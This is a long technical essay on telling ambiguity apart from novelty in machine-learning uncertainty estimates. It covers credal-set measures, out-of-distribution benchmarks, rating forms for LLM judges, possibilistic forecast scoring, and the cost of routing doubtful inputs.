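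A simple check for disentanglement is the correlation between the two estimates. A high correlation, like the one in the evidence that *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* cites, is a warning sign, but the ideal value depends on the test inputs. Suppose both signals are perfect, so each is 1 when its factor is present and 0 otherwise. With all four groups in equal numbers, the correlation between the signals is 0. With only the three groups of the Dirty-MNIST design, in equal numbers, it is −0.5, because no input has both factors. With only clear familiar and ambiguous unfamiliar inputs, it is 1, so a perfect system would look completely entangled. A tester should therefore calculate the correlation on a balanced set of groups, or use the AUROCs for separate pairs of groups.

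### Human disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

Votes from many annotators measure ambiguity independently of the system. In CIFAR-10H, for example, each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has about 51 labels from different people. A tester can put images with split votes in the ambiguous group and images with unanimous votes in the clear group.

Hofman and colleagues checked whether credal sets contain the distribution of the annotators' labels. On a small collection of MRI scans, the sets from the relative-likelihood method of Löhr and colleagues contained it for 83% of the scans, compared with 27% for credal ensembling. But the relative-likelihood method's probability intervals were 0.67 wide on average, compared with 0.13 for credal ensembling. Wider intervals contain the distribution more easily, so a tester has to report the width as well.

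On microscope images of mouse bone, none of the three credal methods tested succeeded for more than 5% of the images. The check is very strict, though. A set counts as correct only if it comes within 0.005 of the share of votes for every class. If every annotator chooses the same class and the set gives it a probability of 0.95 to 0.99, the set fails. The votes are also a small sample, about 15 per image. With exactly 15 votes, no class can get a share within 0.005 of one half, so a system that correctly gave two classes a probability of exactly 0.5 each would always fail.

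Hofman and colleagues also measured the distance between the predicted probabilities and the votes, which avoids this all-or-nothing scoring. On the bone images, the average distance was 0.22 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible error). Even a perfect prediction of 0.5 would differ from 15 random votes by about 0.10 on average, so part of the distance on contested images is noise in the votes. A ranking test is a simpler way to judge separation. The tester checks how often the ambiguity signal is higher for a contested image than for a unanimous one, and whether the novelty signal stays the same.

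Annotators may also disagree because they lack knowledge. Two people who have never studied birds may give different names to a bird that an expert identifies at once. Hofman and colleagues leave this possibility aside and treat the votes as part of the process that generates the data. A tester who wants to measure ambiguity should use annotators who know the options well.

### Whether OOD tests ask the right question

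Li and colleagues (2025) object that popular OOD detectors don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty measure how hard it is to choose among the listed options, and detectors based on features measure how unusual those features are.

The objection also explains how a detector can do well on a benchmark without measuring novelty. If the familiar images are mostly clear and the classifier is unsure about the foreign ones, a measure of ambiguity will separate the two groups. This result depends on the choice of images, and it changes when the tester adds ambiguous familiar ones, as in the worked example.

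Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of OOD detection based on epistemic uncertainty but still find the test useful, because it reveals differences between methods that selective prediction does not. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the average scores of six uncertainty measures differed by at most 0.6 points on selective prediction and by 6.5 points on detecting house numbers. The larger gap shows that the measures behave differently, but not which of them measures novelty, because the test may be sensitive to something else.

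A more practical reply is that the source of an input often doesn't matter. If the system reads a foreign "7" correctly, its user may not want an alarm, and a detector that flags only doubtful answers may be more useful than one that recognizes foreign handwriting. Hofman and colleagues similarly say that the right method depends on the task and that no ranking holds for all tasks. This reply works for a system that handles every doubtful input the same way, but a system that responds differently to ambiguity and novelty still has to tell them apart.

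The four-group test partly answers the objection because it includes the ambiguous inputs that expose this kind of detector, but it covers only the kinds of novelty the tester thought to include.

Selective prediction penalizes a system for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, so it can't substitute for a test of that separation. It usually rates a measure of epistemic uncertainty by whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But a system that has learned the ambiguous stroke well will still be wrong about it half the time, and a good measure should stay low whether the answer is right or wrong.

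### Measures of credal uncertainty

To test a system that outputs credal sets, a builder first has to turn each set into numbers. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, base their measures on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of options:

- Total uncertainty is one minus the highest guaranteed probability of any option, where an option's guaranteed probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it.
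- Aleatoric uncertainty is a range. Each distribution in the set contributes one minus the probability of its favorite option.
- Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set.

The next table applies them to three credal sets for the digit system.

| Input | Probability of "1" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean "1" | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.02 |
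| Stroke | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Shoe | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.45 |

The clean "1" and the stroke have the same epistemic number, as they should if it measures novelty. The wide aleatoric range for the shoe correctly indicates that the system cannot determine how ambiguous the shoe is. If a program keeps only the lower end of that range, 0.05, the shoe looks less ambiguous than the clean "1".

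Some older measures lack this property. A popular one, which Löhr and colleagues used, is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. If the probability of "1" runs from 0.45 to 0.55, this gives 0.007 bits. If it runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the interval is just as wide but the result is 0.32 bits, about 45 times as much. The measure therefore depends on how ambiguous the input is as well as on how much the distributions disagree, which makes it a poor choice for a signal that should ignore ambiguity. Treating the two intervals differently does make sense in some applications, because going from 0.05 to 0.15 more than triples the odds, while going from 0.45 to 0.55 raises them by only half.

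González-García and colleagues tested their measures on 64 tabular data sets by rejecting the most uncertain cases and tracking accuracy on the rest. On the 59 data sets with at most ten classes, the average score was 89.2 when they rejected cases by aleatoric uncertainty, 88.6 by total uncertainty and 86.8 by epistemic uncertainty. Their epistemic measure clearly beat the entropy difference, which scored 79.5. Aleatoric uncertainty probably scored highest because many errors occur where classes overlap. The test supports using the measures to predict errors, but the experiments did not include a separate test of novelty.

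The same paper describes a case in which the measures fail badly. The researchers took a credal set built from ten networks and added a model that always predicts the same class with certainty. The accuracy curves for total and epistemic uncertainty then reversed, so accuracy fell as they rejected the images rated most uncertain.

Suppose, for example, that the possible digits are "1", "4" and "7", and the added model always answers "4". It gives "1" and "7" a probability of zero, so their guaranteed probabilities are zero. If all the good models give a clean "1" no chance of being a "4", the guaranteed probability of "4" is zero too, and total uncertainty is 1. If they all give a smudged "1" a 5% chance of being a "4", total uncertainty falls to 0.95, so the smudged digit looks less uncertain than the clean one.

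González-García and colleagues blame the bad credal set, not the measures, although they found their measures more sensitive to the bad model than the older measures were. This is fair in theory, because any sensible likelihood threshold would exclude such a model. But a network in a real ensemble can break and start giving a constant output. A builder can guard against this by checking each network's accuracy and recalculating the scores with each network left out in turn. The four-group test would also expose the fault if clear familiar digits received higher novelty scores than ambiguous ones.

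### What the controlled comparisons show

When a new method beats an old one, the gain may come from the network, the training, the representation of uncertainty or the formula that turns this representation into a score. Wang and colleagues removed the differences in networks and training by representing the same predictions in two ways. They took predictions from several networks, or from several random passes through one network, and represented them both as a list of equally weighted probability vectors and as a credal set, which bounds each class's probability by the lowest and highest values predicted. They applied three measures to each representation, using six kinds of model and ten training runs.

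The table gives the average AUROC in percent for four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. SeaShip is a collection of ship photographs, paired with ships from other collections and with corrupted versions of its own images.

| Representation and measure | Other ships | Corrupted ships | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List: mutual information | 86.9 | 82.5 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
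| List: label-wise variance | 86.6 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| List: Wasserstein distance | 88.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 87.3 |
| Set: entropy difference | 85.2 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 87.4 |
| Set: generalized Hartley | 88.6 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Set: maximum mean imprecision | 87.7 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Mutual information is the usual entropy-based measure of disagreement between models. The Wasserstein measure adds up the distance from each vector to a central one. The generalized Hartley measure converts the credal set into masses on sets of options and gives more weight to masses on larger sets.

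A credal set gave the best result every time, but its lead over the best measure on the list was only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Changing the measure while keeping the representation changed the result by 1.7 to 6.3 points. A paper that compared the Hartley measure on credal sets with mutual information on an ensemble would report a gain of 6.5 points on house numbers, but 5.2 of those points are available without credal sets. On selective prediction, the Wasserstein measure on the list did best in the statistical tests.

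The researchers calculated the credal set from the list, so it contains no extra information, and any score for the set is also a score for the list. The Hartley measure's small lead shows that it summarizes disagreement well, not that probability leaves out information. The measure is also impractical with many classes because it requires a calculation for every subset of them.

Hofman and colleagues ran a similar check in their *probly* benchmark, changing only the uncertainty measure and keeping the trained models, random seeds and test images the same. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images was 90.1% with the entropy-based measure and 79.9% with a measure based on the most probable class. The latter is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class, even if one gives it a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95. For selective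 prediction on CIFAR-10, the measures performed almost equally well.

The main part of the benchmark compares 23 methods on the same basic network for each data set. The table shows AUROCs in percent for some of them. "Near" images resemble the training classes more closely than "far" ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
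| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Relative likelihood | 91.7 | 95.1 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Evidential deep learning | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |

The credal methods beat the ordinary ensemble by about one to two points. The credal methods may be better, but the methods also use different measures, and experiments by Wang and colleagues show that changing the measure alone can produce a gain of this size.

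DDU did better than a single network on CIFAR-10 but almost ten points worse on novel images that resemble ImageNet's. Hofman and colleagues still recommend it as an efficient alternative to an ensemble. That is reasonable when there are few classes or the inputs are very unlike the training data, but DDU is worth testing first on a task with many similar classes.

Some of the lowest scores are weak evidence against the methods that got them. NatPN, a method that outputs Dirichlet parameters, got an AUROC of 22% on the far images for CIFAR-10, so reversing its score would have given 78%. A result so far below chance may come from the implementation or from a score read in the wrong direction.

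The benchmark also tested active learning, where a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should identify the examples whose labels would teach the system most. On one tabular data set, an ensemble that selected examples by epistemic uncertainty had an average accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 85.7% when it selected them by total uncertainty. A plain network trained on randomly selected examples reached 87.5%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty helps because it is high near the boundaries between classes. They add that the problem may be inaccurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of selecting by it. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did equally well with either measure.

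None of these comparisons fully isolates the representation. The main *probly* results and the tests of random-set networks compare whole methods, which differ in their losses and in the number of networks. Some of the comparisons for DAPPr also use different sets of training runs. The experiments of Wang and colleagues come closest, but they cover only credal sets built from a list of predictions, and none of them tests a separate group of ambiguous familiar inputs.

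### How a test can mislead

A good result can have several causes other than a good novelty signal:

- The foreign images differ in a trivial feature. Digits and clothing differ in how much of the image is bright, and a detector may respond to nothing else. A tester can run a deliberately crude detector, such as average brightness, on the same images. If it does almost as well, the test is too easy.
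- The foreign images contain familiar objects. Researchers created NINCO, one of the collections in *probly*, after finding such errors in earlier test sets for ImageNet. They inspected each of its 5,879 images to make sure that none showed an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
- Someone tuned the detector on the novelty in the test. A builder who chooses the measure, the layer or the threshold that works best on house numbers will overestimate how well it works on anything else. The final test should use kinds of unfamiliar input that played no part in these choices.
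- The ambiguous inputs are rare in the training data. A high novelty score for such an input may then be correct, and the test cannot show whether the signal is responding to ambiguity or to rarity. The tester can add more ambiguous examples to the training data and see whether the novelty score falls while the ambiguity score stays the same.
- The probabilistic baseline is weak. The softmax scores that Padhy and colleagues and Manchingal and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 and house numbers differ by almost 23 points, which is more than nearly any gain that researchers have claimed for a new representation. A possibilistic method should therefore face a well-trained softmax network and an ensemble with the same computing budget, each with a separate novelty score and the best measure available for it.

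## Reporting the two signals and acting on them

Annotators' votes can measure ambiguity only if the form lets annotators express it, and most forms accept only one label per item. An annotator who thinks two labels are equally correct has to pick one, and so does an annotator who has no idea which is correct. Their votes look the same, just as the stroke and the shoe get the same probability vector. This problem is common when evaluating AI systems, because people or other language models grade the outputs on such forms.

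### Letting raters mark more than one label

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how rating forms that allow only one answer affect the selection of model judges, language models that replace human raters. Evaluators usually choose a judge by how well its ratings agree with human ones. Rating indeterminacy means that one person finds several labels reasonable, because the item lacks context or the label is vaguely defined. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of a different label.

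Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Suppose 20% of raters mark a comment only as "toxic", 50% only as "not toxic" and 30% as both. The rates are then 0.5 for "toxic" and 0.8 for "not toxic", which sum to 1.3. If raters had to choose one label, and those who accept both split evenly, the rates would be 0.35 and 0.65.

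Nobody can tell from those votes which labels each rater found reasonable. A 35–65 split could come from raters who were all sure of their answer, or from raters who all accepted both labels but chose "not toxic" more often. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the form has a separate option for each possible set. A yes-or-no form meets this condition if it adds a "maybe" and tells raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

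The information lost by forcing a choice can change a decision. Suppose a website blocks any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic. If 35% of raters choose "toxic" and 65% choose "not toxic", the comment stays up. But if 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the share who would accept "toxic" is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.545, and the website should block the comment under its rule. Response sets let whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat ambiguous comments, instead of leaving each rater to decide privately. A cautious moderator, for example, can block every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading.

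Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They gave commercial language models both kinds of form and sampled each model ten times per item. They then selected judges by various measures of agreement with human ratings, and checked how well those judges filtered content and estimated how common a property is. In the published version, which covers nine models, they report that judges selected with forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

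In the August 2025 version, which covers eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, agreed best with the forced-choice votes on the toxicity task, and Mistral Small came seventh. Judged by response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The ranking is of little use now that these models are old, but the cause of the reversal could affect newer models too.

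The models differed widely in how they resolved indeterminacy. In a task on the fluency of summaries, when a model chose the negative label, the probability that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Two models can therefore accept the same labels and still give different forced choices.

However, the human response sets in these experiments were simulated. The data sets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They kept this chance the same for every item in a task and repeated the analysis over the range of values they had estimated for the models. Their best measure had an advantage because it used the assumed chance. A version that estimated the chance from 100 pairs of ratings did almost as well, but those pairs came from the same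 simulation. The experiments show that forced choices can seriously mislead an evaluator. How often this happens in practice depends on how people fill in both forms, which the study did not measure.

One result does not depend on that assumed chance. When the researchers treated people's forced choices as their complete response sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo still ranked first for the fluency task on one common agreement measure. Yet the model's estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent was off by 0.28 more than the best judge's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

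Guerdan and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have only forced-choice votes compare the full distribution of votes instead of the majority label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's was the measure that worked best. It heavily penalizes a judge for giving almost no weight to a label that many people chose. It did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed chance reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

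### A separate mark for "cannot judge"

In the toxicity task, raters could mark "yes", "no" or both, but could not leave both blank. They were told to mark every label that could reasonably apply. For a rater who can't read the comment's language, either label could apply, so the sensible answer is to mark both. A fluent reader who finds the comment toxic on one reading and harmless on another would give the same answer.

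The next table shows how a "cannot judge" mark would help. Each item has 100 made-up raters, and those with no single preferred label split evenly when forced to choose.

| Item | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Cannot judge | Forced-choice votes | Label rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Two reasonable readings | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
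| Unknown language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Two readings, half the raters can't follow | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The forced-choice votes are the same for all four items. The label rates differ between the middle two items but are identical for the top and bottom ones. With two labels, the rates sum to one plus the share of raters who mark both, minus the share who cannot judge, so the two shares can cancel. An evaluator should therefore store how many raters gave each response and calculate label rates only from those who could judge.

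A "cannot judge" mark is worth adding when raters may lack the necessary knowledge, as with medical answers, computer code or regional slang. It is less useful if every rater is an expert and the only difficulty is a vague definition. It also gives careless raters an easy way to skip work, so an evaluator should check whether some people use it far more than others on the same items. Model judges may misuse it too, since language models are only moderately good at identifying the source of their uncertainty.

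The "cannot judge" mark should not also mean "no label fits". A doctor who must choose between eczema and psoriasis, but recognises ringworm, can judge the case. The form is missing the right option. If the doctor has to tick "cannot judge", the evaluator will look for a better-qualified rater instead of correcting the list of diagnoses.

### A scorecard for forecasts that admit ignorance

Forecasters face the same reporting problem when they want to say both which outcomes are plausible and how far to trust the forecast. Lawson's scorecard, from April 2026, is an attempt to report these separately and grade them once the outcome is known. His examples use the US Storm Prediction Center's six levels of severe storm risk: none, marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high.

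In one example, conditions strongly favor severe storms. "Moderate" has a possibility of 0.75, "enhanced" 0.20, "high" 0.15, "slight" 0.10, "none" 0.05 and "marginal" 0. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster reports three numbers for "moderate":

- Its possibility is 0.75.
- Ignorance is one minus the height, or 0.25.
- Conditional necessity is one minus the runner-up's possibility divided by the height, or 1 − 0.20/0.75 ≈ 0.733.

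The division is necessary because the ordinary formula breaks down for a subnormal distribution.

After the event, the scorecard has five numbers, which the table shows for this forecast under two possible outcomes. "Rescaled" means divided by the height.

| Score | Definition | If "moderate" occurs | If "enhanced" occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth | Rescaled possibility of the actual outcome | 1.00 | 0.27 |
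| Diffuseness | Average rescaled possibility | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Support margin | Depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Ignorance | One minus the height | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional necessity of the truth | One minus the largest rescaled possibility among the other outcomes | 0.73 | 0 |

A positive support margin means the forecast gave the actual outcome more support than the average outcome. Lawson uses the margin together with ignorance to distinguish uncertainty from confident error. An uncertain forecast that correctly favors "enhanced" has a support margin of 0.56 and an ignorance of 0.45. A forecast that confidently predicts no storms when "moderate" occurs has a margin of −0.20 and an ignorance of 0.15.

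In another example, which Lawson calls "ambiguous", "marginal" and "slight" each have a possibility of 0.50, "none" has 0.30 and the rest have 0. Ignorance is 0.50, and neither leading option has any conditional necessity. The example mixes ambiguity with ignorance, although the scorecard can separate them. A forecaster who had seen hundreds of such days split evenly between "marginal" and "slight" could report (0.60, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the six levels, which would keep the tie but reduce ignorance to 0.

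Lawson's description of the weather mainly explains the tie. Instability is moderate, the winds vary and it is unclear whether storms will form. But his coin example implies that well-understood chance should get full height. A builder who copies the storm example and lowers the height whenever two options are close will get an ignorance score that rises with ambiguity, the same fault that evidential training has.

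### How to grade an admission of ignorance

The five scores do not test whether the reported ignorance was justified. Four of them use only the rescaled values and the fifth is the ignorance figure itself, so a forecaster could report any height without affecting the other four. Lawson suggests checking whether forecasts with high ignorance have lower support margins on average, as they should if ignorance tracks difficulty. The check is sensible, but ambiguity can also produce that pattern. Ties raise diffuseness, which lowers the margin, so an ignorance score that responded only to ties could pass the check.

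Lawson also converts possibilities to probabilities so he can use standard forecast scores. He assigns a probability equal to the ignorance to an extra outcome, "unsure", and divides the rest among the real outcomes in proportion to their possibilities. In his worked example, "enhanced" has the highest possibility, so the height is 0.60, and the possibilities sum to 1.35. "Unsure" gets 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for the real outcomes, and "enhanced" gets 0.60 × 0.60/1.35 ≈ 0.267. Dividing its possibility by the sum alone would give 0.444.

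Lawson grades the result by surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. If "enhanced" occurs, the surprise is 1.91 bits with the "unsure" outcome and 1.17 bits without it. This 0.74-bit difference penalizes the forecaster for admitting uncertainty, although Lawson describes it as the penalty for ignoring admitted uncertainty. The conversion multiplies the probability of every real outcome by the height, so the surprise always rises by −log₂(height), whether the forecast was good or bad. Since "unsure" can never be the outcome that occurs, a forecaster who wants the best score should always report a height of 1.

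High ignorance also does not reduce the surprise when a forecast gives the observed outcome a possibility of 0, because the conversion turns 0 into 0 at any height. The confident forecast of no storms gave "moderate" a possibility of 0. Lawson replaces that zero with 0.01 to keep the surprise finite, which gives 6.64 bits. He remarks that the forecast's low ignorance left little cushion, but higher ignorance would have given the same result.

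The remedy is to use a test in which "unsure" can sometimes be the best-scoring answer. Lawson notes that an application with outcomes outside the list would need this. In the digit system, a tester could include shoes and count "none of these" as the correct answer for them. Reporting novelty would then raise the system's score on shoes and lower it on digits. A storm forecast's outcome is always on the list, so a tester could instead ask the forecaster for the probability that the top choice is wrong and compare it with the error rate.

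Lawson's evidence all comes from 800 synthetic forecast days, which he generated from approximate storm frequencies. He set the average ignorance by hand, from about 0.06 on days with no risk to 0.52 on high-risk days, and made the forecasts less accurate on those rarer days, from 82% correct down to 18%. Ignorance therefore tracks difficulty in these data by design. Even so, forecasts with higher conditional necessity were hardly more accurate than the overall 83%, except for a slight rise when conditional necessity exceeded 0.8. The simulation illustrates how to read the scores, but testing whether they are useful requires real forecasts.

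### The counterpart in belief functions

Lawson claims that his ignorance measure has no direct counterpart in the theory of belief functions, since it measures gaps in a system's coverage and not conflict between pieces of evidence. As arithmetic, the claim is wrong. Belief functions can reproduce the storm forecast exactly with these masses:

- 0.55 on "moderate" alone
- 0.05 on each of four larger sets, which add "enhanced", then "high", then "slight", then "none"
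- 0.25 on the empty set.

The plausibility of each outcome then equals its possibility in the forecast, and the mass on the empty set equals the ignorance.

The meaning is a better defense of his claim. Mass on the empty set usually indicates conflict or an answer outside the list, and Lawson assumes that the actual outcome is always on the list. If the missing 0.25 stands for a lack of knowledge, the usual choice is to put it on the whole list. That adds 0.25 to every plausibility, so "moderate" rises to 1 and "marginal" from 0 to 0.25. The ignorance then shows in the lowest plausibility instead of the height. Both versions give "moderate" a belief of 0.55, but Lawson's forecast rules out "marginal" completely even though a quarter of its evidence is missing. A forecaster who doubts the whole forecast should not be certain that "marginal" is impossible, so putting the mass on the whole list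 represents that doubt better.

### Betting, caution and the choice of rule

When a system must choose an action, it can use Smets's pignistic rule to turn its masses into probabilities. The rule splits the mass on each set equally among the set's members. This gives the probabilities someone would use if forced to bet, hence the name, from the Latin *pignus*, a wager. If "1" has possibility 1 and "7" has possibility 0.4, the masses are 0.6 on "1" alone and 0.4 on the pair, so the pignistic probability of "1" is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.

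Lawson's conversion does not coincide with the pignistic rule when the height is 1, although he says it does. His method gives "1" a probability of 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The next table shows that the difference can matter if the loss is 20 for an error and 5 for human review. It also includes a worst-case rule, which uses the lowest probability that the possibilities allow.

| Rule | Probability of "1" | Expected cost of answering "1" | Cheaper choice |
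|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 0.80 | 4.0 | Answer |
| Proportional, as in Lawson's conversion | 0.71 | 5.7 | Review |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 8.0 | Review |

The proportional rule is the hardest to justify. If four options have possibilities of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the necessity of the leading option is 0.5. Its probability should therefore be at least 0.5, but the proportional rule gives it 0.4. The pignistic rule gives it 0.625 and always stays within the bounds.

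The pignistic rule treats ignorance as equal odds, so its probabilities change when a developer splits one option into two. This weakness is tolerable when the system makes many low-stakes decisions and has a natural list of options. When one error would be very damaging, the worst-case rule is safer, though it triggers many unnecessary reviews if the bounds are wide.

Neither rule determines whether to ask a question or call a person, because both work with probabilities of the listed options. The system still needs its novelty signal for that choice.

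Even when both numbers are reported well, someone must still decide whether ignorance is a reason to act or to wait. Lawson adapts a grid that the UK Met Office uses for weather warnings, with severity on one axis and confidence on the other. High severity with high confidence means "act now", and low severity or low confidence means "monitor". He offers the grid only as an illustration. For a system that reads prescriptions or sorts medical scans, low confidence about a severe outcome is a reason to call someone at once. The cases differ because a false storm warning is expensive and may weaken trust in later ones, while a missed tumor does far more harm than an unneeded second look at a scan.

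### Routing 100 doubtful inputs

A small calculation shows how much a system can gain by telling ambiguity from novelty. Suppose 100 inputs are too doubtful to answer directly, of which 70 are ambiguous and 30 are unfamiliar. The penalty is 1 for asking a clarifying question, 5 for a review and 20 for an error. A clarifying question always settles an ambiguous input, but the system still makes an error on an unfamiliar one. A review settles both kinds. If the system answers at once, it gets half of the ambiguous inputs right and none of the unfamiliar ones.

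| Strategy | Cost of 70 ambiguous inputs | Cost of 30 unfamiliar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 700 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Always ask | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Always review | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Perfect routing | 70 | 150 | 220 |

Perfect routing sends every ambiguous input to a question and every unfamiliar one to a review, and it costs less than half as much as reviewing everything. A real system will misroute some inputs. Sending an ambiguous input to review wastes 4, and asking about an unfamiliar one wastes 16, because the question costs 1 and the error 20 where a review would have cost 5. If the system misroutes a share e of each kind, the total is

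220 + (70 × 4 + 30 × 16)e = 220 + 760e.

This is below 500 only if e is less than about 37%. A fairly poor router can therefore still save money, but one that guesses at random costs 600, which is more than having no router.

The two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, so the system should weigh them differently. If the chance that an input is unfamiliar is q, the expected loss is 1 + 20q for asking and 5 for reviewing. Reviewing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever q is above 0.20. A system that chooses whichever action seems more likely to be right uses a threshold of 0.50, so it will ask far too many pointless questions. If the system knows only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.50, the expected loss from asking could be as high as 11, compared with 5 for reviewing, so a cautious system would choose a review.

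The costs also show why the choice of test matters. The made-up detector with three score levels had an AUROC of 91% for telling unfamiliar inputs from clear familiar ones, but it gave a high score to 60% of the unfamiliar inputs and 80% of the ambiguous ones. Reviewing the inputs with high scores and asking about the rest would cost 636, compared with 500 for reviewing everything. Among the 100 doubtful inputs, the share that is unfamiliar is 24% at the high score, 39% at the medium score and 100% at the low one. All of these are above 20%, the point at which reviewing becomes cheaper than asking, so the cheapest policy is to review every input whatever its score.

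The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If only 10 of the 100 are unfamiliar, always asking costs 300 and becomes the best alternative to routing. Perfect routing costs 140, and misrouting a share e of the inputs adds 520e, so the router is worthwhile only if it misroutes less than about 31% of them. A builder should estimate the mix from actual use, since a test set with equal groups would give the wrong threshold.

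A better question can replace much of what the router does. Suppose the system always asks "Is this a 1, a 7 or neither?" and sends the input to a reviewer if the user picks "neither". If a share s of users pick "neither" for unfamiliar inputs, and nobody picks it for ambiguous ones, the total cost is 700 − 450s. This is lower than the cost of constant review when s is above 44%. If every user answers correctly, the cost is 250, which is 30 more than with perfect routing, and the system needs no novelty signal. The approach fails when the user cannot recognize the input either, as with a patient who has a rare disease, or when there is no user to ask, as in an automatic mail sorter.

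A system with no reviewer can either ask or abstain. Suppose that leaving the user without an answer carries a loss of 10. Abstaining then has a lower expected loss than asking only if the chance of an unfamiliar input is above 45%. When the system abstains, its message should give the reason. "This does not look like a digit" may prompt a user to notice that they uploaded the wrong photograph, while "I am not sure" gives them nothing to correct.
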